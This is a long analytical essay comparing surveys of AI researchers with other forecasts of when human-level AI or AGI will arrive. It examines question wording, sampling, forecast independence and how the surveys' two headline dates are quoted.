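One use of the surveys is to test claims of consensus, which even members of a field can get wrong. While the first ESPAI was under way, Grace (2016), in *Metasurvey*, invited readers to guess the median answers. She mentioned a survey that had asked philosophers to guess their colleagues' views. They often guessed wrong, and on four of thirty questions they were mistaken about which view was the most popular. AI researchers may make similar mistakes, so a prominent professor's report of what "everyone in the field" expects is a poor substitute for a survey.

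Another use is to track change. The ESPAI's organisers have kept nearly all the questions identical, which helps even if the wording biases the answers. If a question shifts answers by *b* in both waves, the shift drops out of the comparison:

(second answer + *b*) − (first answer + *b*) = second answer − first answer

The 13-year shift in the HLMI date, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, is better evidence about opinion than either date alone, but only if *b* stays the same and the organisers keep surveying the same kind of people.

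Answers to the questions about risk changed in ways that the predicted dates do not show. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, far more than chance would explain in samples of 167 and 263 people. It was almost unchanged in 2023, at 70%, although the predicted date for HLMI moved much earlier that year. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38% from 2022 to 2023, so researchers came to expect HLMI sooner without becoming more pessimistic about it.

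Researchers' opinions also help predict how they will react to warnings and rules. In 2023, 55% of those asked by Grace and colleagues thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, which is useful to know for anyone who wants researchers to take a warning seriously. Asked which speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. A proposal to slow AI down would therefore divide researchers, while one to fund more safety research would probably be popular. These predictions don't depend on researchers being right about AI, because someone who thinks HLMI is a century away will react to a new rule in the same way whether or not it is.

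### Can a published date change the next one?

Stated expectations also matter to sociologists because they can affect what happens. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises for their momentum, especially before anyone has shown that the product is useful. Until then, investors have to keep paying on the basis of expectations alone. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject.

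Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar who co-wrote that article, had earlier described how a promise turns into an obligation. Engineers say that something will be possible. If funders and competitors believe them, it becomes a target that attracts money and staff, and the engineers then have to deliver it. The usual example is Moore's law, which began in 1965 as a prediction about how many components would fit on a chip. Chip makers later planned around it, partly because each expected its rivals to keep pace, and their plans helped make it true. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, calls such expectations "performative", meaning that they help create the fields they describe.

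Some AI researchers think that something like this is happening to them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the conferences that the ESPAI draws on, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 74% of those who answered its questions agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. The chapter warns that only 36% of the survey's respondents chose to answer this part, so people annoyed by hype may be over-represented. The answers are also opinions, so they don't measure how much hype affects research.

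The date forecast in one survey could affect the results of the next. Researchers might read it in the news and adjust their own forecasts. An early date might also draw people who believe it into the field, and they would receive invitations once they published. The organisers also link to past surveys in their invitations. AI Impacts discusses whether these links might hint that the questionnaire covers extinction, and points out that the linked abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about timelines. That settles the worry about extinction, but anyone who followed the link would have seen earlier forecasts just before making their own.

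The effect can't have been very strong in 2023. If respondents had simply copied the earlier surveys, the HLMI date would have stayed near 2060. Grace and colleagues also found that authors at NeurIPS and ICML, who were more likely to have seen the survey before, held similar opinions to authors at the four venues added in 2023. Both checks are rough, and the second only tests the effect of earlier invitations, because both groups read the same news. The organisers could test the effect of the links properly by leaving them out of a random half of the e-mails.

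A survey's influence on later surveys through investment is harder to study. If early dates attract investment that brings HLMI closer, later respondents would be right to give earlier dates, and nobody could tell from their answers how much the first survey had contributed. The contribution is probably small, because companies and investors hear many other forecasts and can watch the technology improve.

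### Opinions that depend on the question

The wording effects also weaken the second premise, that the answers are fair evidence of what researchers think. If one question gives 2047 and a very similar one gives 2116, then "researchers expect it in 2047" is as doubtful when read as a report of their opinion as when read as a forecast.

Some opinions depend less on wording than the dates do. The ESPAI has four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, and in 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. But all four questions require a percentage. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which another group of people first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that this is so far a single surprising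 finding, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Her reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show how firmly people believe the 5% figure.

Changing the kind of question changes the apparent opinion of the field even more. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that the ESPAI treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and asks them for probabilities, which hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. In summer 2024 they instead asked thousands of researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the 3,718 written answers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs.

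Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a question about people's biggest worry can't show what else worries them. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The ESPAI results are consistent with this. When the organisers asked in 2023 how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh by the share choosing "extreme".

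The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding these to the 3% gives about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories. Even 12% is a small minority, so the finding that researchers mostly have nearer problems in mind still holds.

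O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI "is inevitable", without defining AGI. 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Although O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for predictions, this question requires one, and it is vaguer than the ESPAI's. Someone who expects AGI in 300 years should agree, while someone who expects it in ten years but thinks a war could prevent it should disagree. But the answers are correlated with other attitudes. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

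The AAAI survey asked a different question, whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the claim to language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

The 76% figure is compatible with the ESPAI's dates. Suppose a researcher gives current methods only a 20% chance of producing human-level AI by 2047 and, if those methods fail, gives new ideas a 40% chance of producing it by then. The total probability is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%. This researcher would be among the 76% and would also agree with the ESPAI's 2023 headline date.

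### Which researchers are "the field"?

A record of field opinion also needs a definition of the field. When the Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts, its researcher Giancarlo Pasquini told Communications of the ACM that "there's no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Every organiser has to decide who counts, and the surveys that people quote together use different definitions.

| Survey | Who could take part | Answers | Result on human-level AI |
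|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues in the previous year | 2,778 | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020 | 4,260 | 51% call AGI inevitable |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | The AAAI community | 475, fewer on each topic | 76% doubt that scaling current approaches will produce AGI |

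The arXiv list includes social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences. AI was most of the job for 75% of those who answered, and 32 people said their job didn't involve AI at all. The ESPAI's list comes closer to being a list of the people who develop new methods, but it misses researchers who have stopped publishing at the main venues.

AAAI's members have their own leanings. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of its respondents worked mainly in academia, 53% were in North America and about 20% were students. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic (based on explicit rules and logic) to reach human-level reasoning. Today's leading language models rely mainly on learning from data, so people with this view would naturally doubt that scaling current approaches will produce AGI. A survey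 of authors at a machine-learning conference might well find fewer people who hold it.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, and 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose robots and other physical AI. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% is a share of between 150 and 260 people.

The surveys also differ in response rate, though the size of the gap depends on how the rate is defined. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their survey, counting the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire out of 99,516 invited. AI Impacts gives the same survey 4%, counting only the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed, and compares that with 15% for the ESPAI. A fairer comparison counts the people who finished each survey. They made up 5.3% of those invited by O'Donovan and colleagues and about 13% of all the addresses the ESPAI had in 2023, so the ESPAI's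 rate was roughly two and a half times as high. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

Surveys of opinion also go out of date. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, collected their answers before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived. Their survey still records what researchers thought in summer 2024, but anyone who wants to know how researchers would now react to a new law needs a newer survey.

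Findings that recur across different samples and questions are safer to attribute to the field. One such finding is that researchers have both high hopes and serious fears. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. There is no similar agreement on when human-level AI will arrive, partly because the other surveys didn't ask.

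### Why the two readings differ only in degree

People quote AI researchers on HLMI because they assume that researchers know something about it. No government would plan by a survey of astrologers, even if it recorded their beliefs perfectly. If the assumption about researchers is even slightly right, their answers are evidence about the future as well as about the field, and a reader should give them some weight, though how much depends heavily on assumptions about error. Reading the surveys only as a record of opinion gives them no weight as forecasts, which would be right only if researchers' answers were entirely unrelated to when HLMI will arrive. The evidence against their forecasts isn't strong enough to show that.

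Whether to read a survey as a forecast or as a record of opinion depends on the decision it informs. An official drafting rules for AI developers may want to know whether researchers will support the rules, and a good opinion survey can help with that even if every respondent is wrong about the technology. If the same official uses the survey's HLMI date to decide how soon the rules must be ready, the official is treating the survey as a forecast, and its errors as a forecast matter.

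## How do the surveys compare with other forecasts?

There are many forecasts of human-level AI besides the ESPAI. In 2026, a panel of experts put AGI around 2050, the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI, by its own definition, around 2030, and a small group that models AI progress expected machines to take over AI research in 2027.

A forecast deserves more attention if it names a precise event and includes a way to settle whether the event has happened. It also helps if the forecasters get feedback or a reward for accuracy, spend enough time on the answer, and have no stake in what it is. The ESPAI defines its events carefully, but nobody will rule on whether HLMI has arrived, respondents earn nothing extra for a more accurate date, and the questionnaire takes about 15 minutes.

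### Who decides that AGI exists?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put questions about AGI to the panel that Murphy and colleagues described. It published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

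FRI asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. It didn't ask when the system will exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but the year 2047.

Both years are therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century, while the ESPAI's headline dates are not. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The experts' unconditional date is therefore around 2057, which is the better number to compare with the ESPAI's 2042.

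A vote gives the question a clear answer, but it also means that panellists are predicting one another's opinions. According to comments on FRI's post *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised an early report after a reader found an error in how it had handled another question of this type. The post describes the panel as a three-year project, so the voters may have disbanded long before 2050.

Metaculus, a site where anyone can register and forecast, uses fixed tests instead. To count as "general AI", a system must hold a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio without judges identifying it as a machine. It must also pass other tests, including a robotics test in which it assembles a complicated model car. The tests for "weakly general AI" are easier and don't require a robot. A system could pass either set and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

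In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed a median of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. (The copy with these figures is undated, but it has more comments on the weakly general AI question than a copy stored in June, 682 compared with 617.) The middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for general AI had been July 2032 in a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) stored in August 2025, and September 2032 in one that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

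The Metaculus date for weakly general AI has swung much further. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, it was about 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year after that, 2026. By June 2026 it had moved later, to June 2028, so anyone who had expected it to keep getting earlier would have been badly wrong.

Strict tests can also exclude events that a question was meant to capture. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), FRI asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Similarly, a system that did most office work brilliantly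 but couldn't build a model car would not count as general AI under Metaculus's criteria.

A forecast with no test at all is worse. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report*, published on 8 October 2026, with the words "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report never defines AGI. Unusually, Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and he judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But he can't grade this one until he decides what it meant.

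### Rewards, feedback and argument

Metaculus scores its users, and this works well on short-term questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a tournament in which hundreds of entrants predicted events to be decided by September 2026, and the humans shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. Users get no such feedback on the AGI questions, one of which stays open until December 2199 if no general AI appears.

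An AI program won the tournament, so people will soon use AI to forecast when human-level AI will arrive, too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on other kinds of questions.

FRI's panel gets some feedback because it also forecasts things that happen soon. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey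 closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The panel may still be right about December, but most of the progress it expected to take eight months happened within three weeks. This is a reason to suspect its longer forecasts are also too late, though, as with the ESPAI's milestones, it doesn't show by how many years.

In 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasters more time and better incentives, which might be expected to reduce disagreement. Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophes, with rewards for persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to pay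 the forecasters, so the organisers partly rewarded people for predicting what others would say.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) found "minimal convergence" between experts and superforecasters, who disagreed most about AI. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These are forecasts of risk rather than of dates, but the two groups still differed by a factor of about eight after they had months to argue and were paid to do it well.

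By 2026 the AGI dates given by FRI's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. The tournament can't be credited with this agreement, because the panel has different members and answered a different question. But the forecasts show that the two groups can disagree about how dangerous AI is while agreeing fairly closely about when AGI will arrive.

### Extending a curve

Some forecasters don't ask for opinions first. They measure a trend and work out when it will reach some threshold. If the time horizon is *h* today and doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches *H* is

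*d* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours in May 2026, it will reach eight hours in five and a half months, by autumn 2026. The median expert on FRI's panel did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster not until 2028. The trend and the panel's forecasts therefore differ by years, even though the quantity is measurable and the same published data were available to everyone.

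The method gets weaker as the threshold moves away from what METR measures. Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast when AI would automate coding, which they define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, the formula gives the end of 2029 for the three-year threshold and the middle of 2029, about six months earlier, for the one-year threshold.

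The choice of success rate matters even more. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is nearly 11 times the second, a difference equal to almost 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that the method has "huge weaknesses". It's unclear which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether the curve will bend upwards. The three forecasters have since added two other ways of anchoring the model, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

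Epoch AI's Direct Approach model extrapolates from trends in the computing power behind AI rather than from task length. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, with default inputs, the model gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Epoch's staff treated this date as what the historical trends implied, not as their considered view.

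### A model that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which publishes the best-known model of this type. Their forecasts are more detailed than anything in the ESPAI, and much less stable. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. (With a long tail of late dates, the most likely single year comes before the median.)

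The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, predicted that coding would be automated three to five years later than the previous model had. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

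METR's report on Anthropic then came out, and Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They describe such systems as able to automate all white-collar work.

The report surprised their own model. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, progress due to AI alone was running at about

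1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times its old rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of that size by November 2026 less than a 4% chance.

This feedback is useful, and ESPAI respondents get nothing like it. The group concluded that progress is faster than the model had allowed. A sceptic could instead conclude that a model which fails within three months shouldn't persuade anyone about 2027, or that the measurement is wrong. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old rate, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.2.

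Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, and all gave dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The methods mostly extrapolate recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. One extrapolates from employees' reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI.

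Other close observers were less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

### Forecasts by people with money at stake

By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* put the forecasts of laboratory leaders at one to four years. OpenAI has also set a target of building an AI system that can do research by March 2028. Laboratory leaders see models that nobody outside their companies has seen, an advantage that surveys of published authors lack. But they rarely mean the same thing by AGI, nobody scores their forecasts for accuracy, and their companies depend on investors who believe that a huge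 advance is close.

Leaders of AI companies have mixed incentives when they forecast AGI, because saying that it is near may attract both investors and regulators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was calling for the whole industry to slow down while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

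An outside check would help, and the most serious attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic let it study internal data for about 11 weeks, but the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

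Financial markets provide a forecast from people who lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or kill them, so they demand more interest to lend their money. Real rates (those adjusted for inflation) on long-dated bonds were low at the time, so the three concluded that investors did not expect such AI within about 30 years.

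A simplified calculation shows how large the effect should be. Suppose a bond pays a fixed sum after *T* years, and there is a probability *p* that by then AI has made everybody so rich, or so dead, that the payment is worth almost nothing to its owner. The bond's price then falls by a fraction *p*, and its yearly interest rate rises by about

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

For a 30-year bond, that comes to 2.3 percentage points if the chance is 50%, which would be hard to miss. If the chance is 10%, it is only 0.35 points, which ordinary changes in inflation, government debt or the age of the population could easily hide. Low rates in 2023 are therefore evidence that investors didn't think such AI was likely, but hardly evidence that they had ruled it out.

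The main objection is that prices reflect only what traders believe, and most traders may never have thought about the question. An investor who correctly foresees extinction also can't profit much from being right. Chow and his co-authors reply that such an investor doesn't have to wait for AI to arrive, only for other investors to change their minds. That's a good reply if other investors will notice in time, but it also means that prices can be wrong until they do. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might also save more, which would push interest rates down instead of up.

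### The same word for different events

The table compares these forecasts on the five tests. The two dates for the task-length trend come from the calculation above, with a doubling time of four months.

| Source | Event and date | Way to settle it | Feedback or reward for accuracy | Time spent | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Every task: 2042. Every occupation: 2098 | None | None | About 15 minutes in all | Standing of their own field |
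| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work: 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Vote of the panel | Results of shorter-range questions | 44 minutes per survey (median expert, 2025) | Varies by member |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | Easier tests: September 2027. Harder tests with a robot: November 2030 | Fixed tests | Points | Up to the user | Varies by user |
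| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers: 2027, without a slowdown | None | New data every few months | Months of modelling | They campaign for a pause |
| Task-length trend | 8-hour software tasks: autumn 2026. One-year tasks: mid-2029 | METR's tests | Each new model | Depends on the analyst | METR needs access to the companies |
| Laboratory leaders, early 2026 | AGI, variously defined: 2027 to 2030 | None | None | Unknown | Large |
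| Interest rates, 2023 | Explosive growth or extinction: not within about 30 years | Later growth | Profit or loss | Continuous trading | Traders gain by being right |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the event being forecast, shown in the second column. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things people mean by their AI timelines, from a system with certain abilities to the point at which humans can no longer change the outcome. The effect is clearest where one source dates two events. Metaculus users put three years between their easier and harder tests. FRI's experts put about 20 years between AI that can do eight-hour software tasks and AGI, and ESPAI respondents put 56 years between AI being able to do all tasks and being able to do all occupations.

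But definitions can't explain the whole gap, and in two comparisons they make it harder to explain. HLMI covers physical work and has to cost less than a human, while FRI's AGI covers only non-physical work and may cost five times as much. HLMI should therefore arrive later, yet the ESPAI's date for it is 2042, while the panel's date for AGI is 2050, or around 2057 without the condition. The panel's definition also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority recognise it, which may explain part of the difference. The way the answers are combined could also matter, since the ESPAI averages curves and FRI reports medians.

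The other comparison shows a clearer disagreement. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The medians of FRI's experts imply only about a 20% chance that AI will beat a 90th-percentile professional by 2039, though that is no harder. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, so the report accounts for some of the difference. But Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 even before the report, so the two groups already disagreed widely. A better definition wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about how fast AI will advance.

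### Are the forecasts independent?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that forecast dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods differ, but the people who use them read the same things, and often one another, so their forecasts may not be independent.

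Metaculus users see researchers' forecasts before they enter their own. The background to the question about weakly general AI, as copied by Our World in Data (2023), cites one survey in which half of the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, and another whose combined forecast had a middle range from 2040 to well past 2100. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, reuses Metaculus's criteria in its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The 23 traders on that question arrived at an average date of 2036, which is later than the Metaculus median partly because an average gives more weight to very late dates.

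Several of these sources rely on METR's measurements and will be wrong together if those measurements are misleading. The AI Futures Project built its model on METR's time horizons and revised its forecasts because of METR's report. FRI asks its panel to forecast the same time horizons, and it worked with METR on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2025).

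If five sources have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as good as that of 1.7 independent sources, according to the formula for shared errors in the section on disagreement. Counting five early dates as five pieces of evidence assumes a correlation of zero, which is very unlikely because the sources are linked.

The ESPAI's answers from December 2024 have the advantage of being independent of the time horizons, revenues and reports of 2026, which didn't exist yet. But they also leave out everything researchers have learned since.

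### What a survey of researchers adds

The ESPAI has far more participants than most other forecasts, and it samples a defined population. The analysis of its latest wave used answers from 1,580 people on a known list of published authors, so readers can calculate the response rate and debate who is missing. About 1,900 people have forecast general AI on Metaculus, but they are whoever chose to take part, and nobody can say what population they represent. The AI Futures forecasts come from a handful of people who work together.

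The ESPAI's record goes back furthest, to 2016. Metaculus's question about general AI has been open since 2020, and FRI began its panel in 2025.

FRI's design is better for tracking changes of opinion over shorter periods because it surveys the same people again. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases came from people changing their answers, whereas newcomers to the field may account for part of any change in an ESPAI date. FRI also collects written reasons, so readers can check whether a forecaster had an argument or just picked a round number.

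The ESPAI's greatest disadvantage in 2026 is its age. AI Impacts published the latest answers 21 months after collecting them, while Metaculus users can respond to news the same day and the AI Futures Project responded to METR's report in five days. But a forecaster who reacts to every report will sometimes have to reverse course, as the AI Futures Project did within a year.

The organisers could make the next survey much easier to compare with other forecasts. They already assign questions at random, so they could give some respondents FRI's definition of AGI and others the Metaculus tests. If the researchers then gave dates close to those from FRI's panel or Metaculus, most of the present gap would be due to differing definitions of the event rather than differences between the groups of forecasters. If the dates were still far apart, the differences between the groups would be the cause.

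## Which of the two dates gets quoted, and is the choice fair?

A writer who wants one date from the latest ESPAI can truthfully give 2042 or 2098. Most writers give the date for tasks. When Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 results for AI Impacts, he found that the HLMI numbers had been "far more widely reported" than the FAOL ones. He attributes this partly to the organisers' presentation, which lacked a single headline result and so "left room for selective interpretations".

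The survey organisers give both dates in their own abstracts. In 2017, Grace and colleagues reported in a single sentence a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks in 45 years and of automating all jobs in 120. For the 2023 survey, the abstract by Grace and colleagues gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

However, someone who reads only the abstracts won't learn that the dates conflict. Automating every job sounds like a bigger achievement than outperforming people at every task, so a later date for it looks natural. The 2023 paper explains only after its abstract that the two events are nearly the same and that the organisers don't know why the forecasts differ. The abstract does warn that the share of researchers who see a serious risk of extinction varies "depending on how we asked", but that warning would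 have suited the dates even better.

### Eight documents that cite the surveys

The table covers four documents that cite the 2023 wave, too few to show how common each practice is. One of them, a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, appears twice because its summary and its methods chapter treat the survey differently. In his reanalysis, Adamczewski puts the original FAOL date at 2110 rather than the published 2116.

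| Document | 50% date or dates | Is HLMI defined? |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, summary | 2047 and 2116 | Yes |
| The same review, chapter on methods | 2047, and later the size of the gap | With another survey's definition |
| *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), passage on surveys | Neither | No |
| AI Impacts, reanalysis | 2047 and 2110, then a combined 2073 | Yes |
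| thezvi, essay | 2047 and 2116, with a preference for 2047 | Yes |

The other four are a set of class slides and three news reports. The slides, Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, list FAOL before HLMI. Among the news reports, Portfolio and VentureBeat cover both questions, while PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, mentions only one.

None of the eight documents relies on the FAOL date alone. Those that discuss the survey at length mostly give both dates, while those that mention it only in a sentence or headline usually leave out the FAOL date. In this sample, the omission looks more like a result of shortening than an attempt to mislead.

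*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* makes an odder choice. Under the heading "When Will AGI Arrive?", it gives the range of 2040 to 2050 from Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. It also cites the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, but only for their views on extinction, so the date it gives comes from a survey about ten years older than the other.

### One abbreviation, three definitions

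The methods chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates to show that survey answers depend on wording. Citing the 2023 ESPAI, it reports that estimates differed by "more than 69 years" when researchers were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which it labels HLMI.

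That description comes from Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, not the ESPAI. The ESPAI's version requires machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which changes "most" to "every", raises the standard from matching a typical person to beating human workers, and adds a condition about cost. The two surveys share the name because the ESPAI's organisers started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and made it more demanding, as Grace and colleagues explain in the supplement to their 2017 paper.

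The swap matters because it makes the conflict between the dates disappear. As explained earlier, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people can certainly do most professions as well as a typical person. So for any year *t*,

P(most professions by *t*) ≥ P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

The date for most professions should come first and the date for every task last. In the survey, researchers put "every task" at 2047 and "every occupation" at 2116, which is the wrong order. If 2047 were the date for "most professions" instead, the order would be right. Researchers would then be predicting that the last and hardest jobs will take another 69 years, which is a sensible view.

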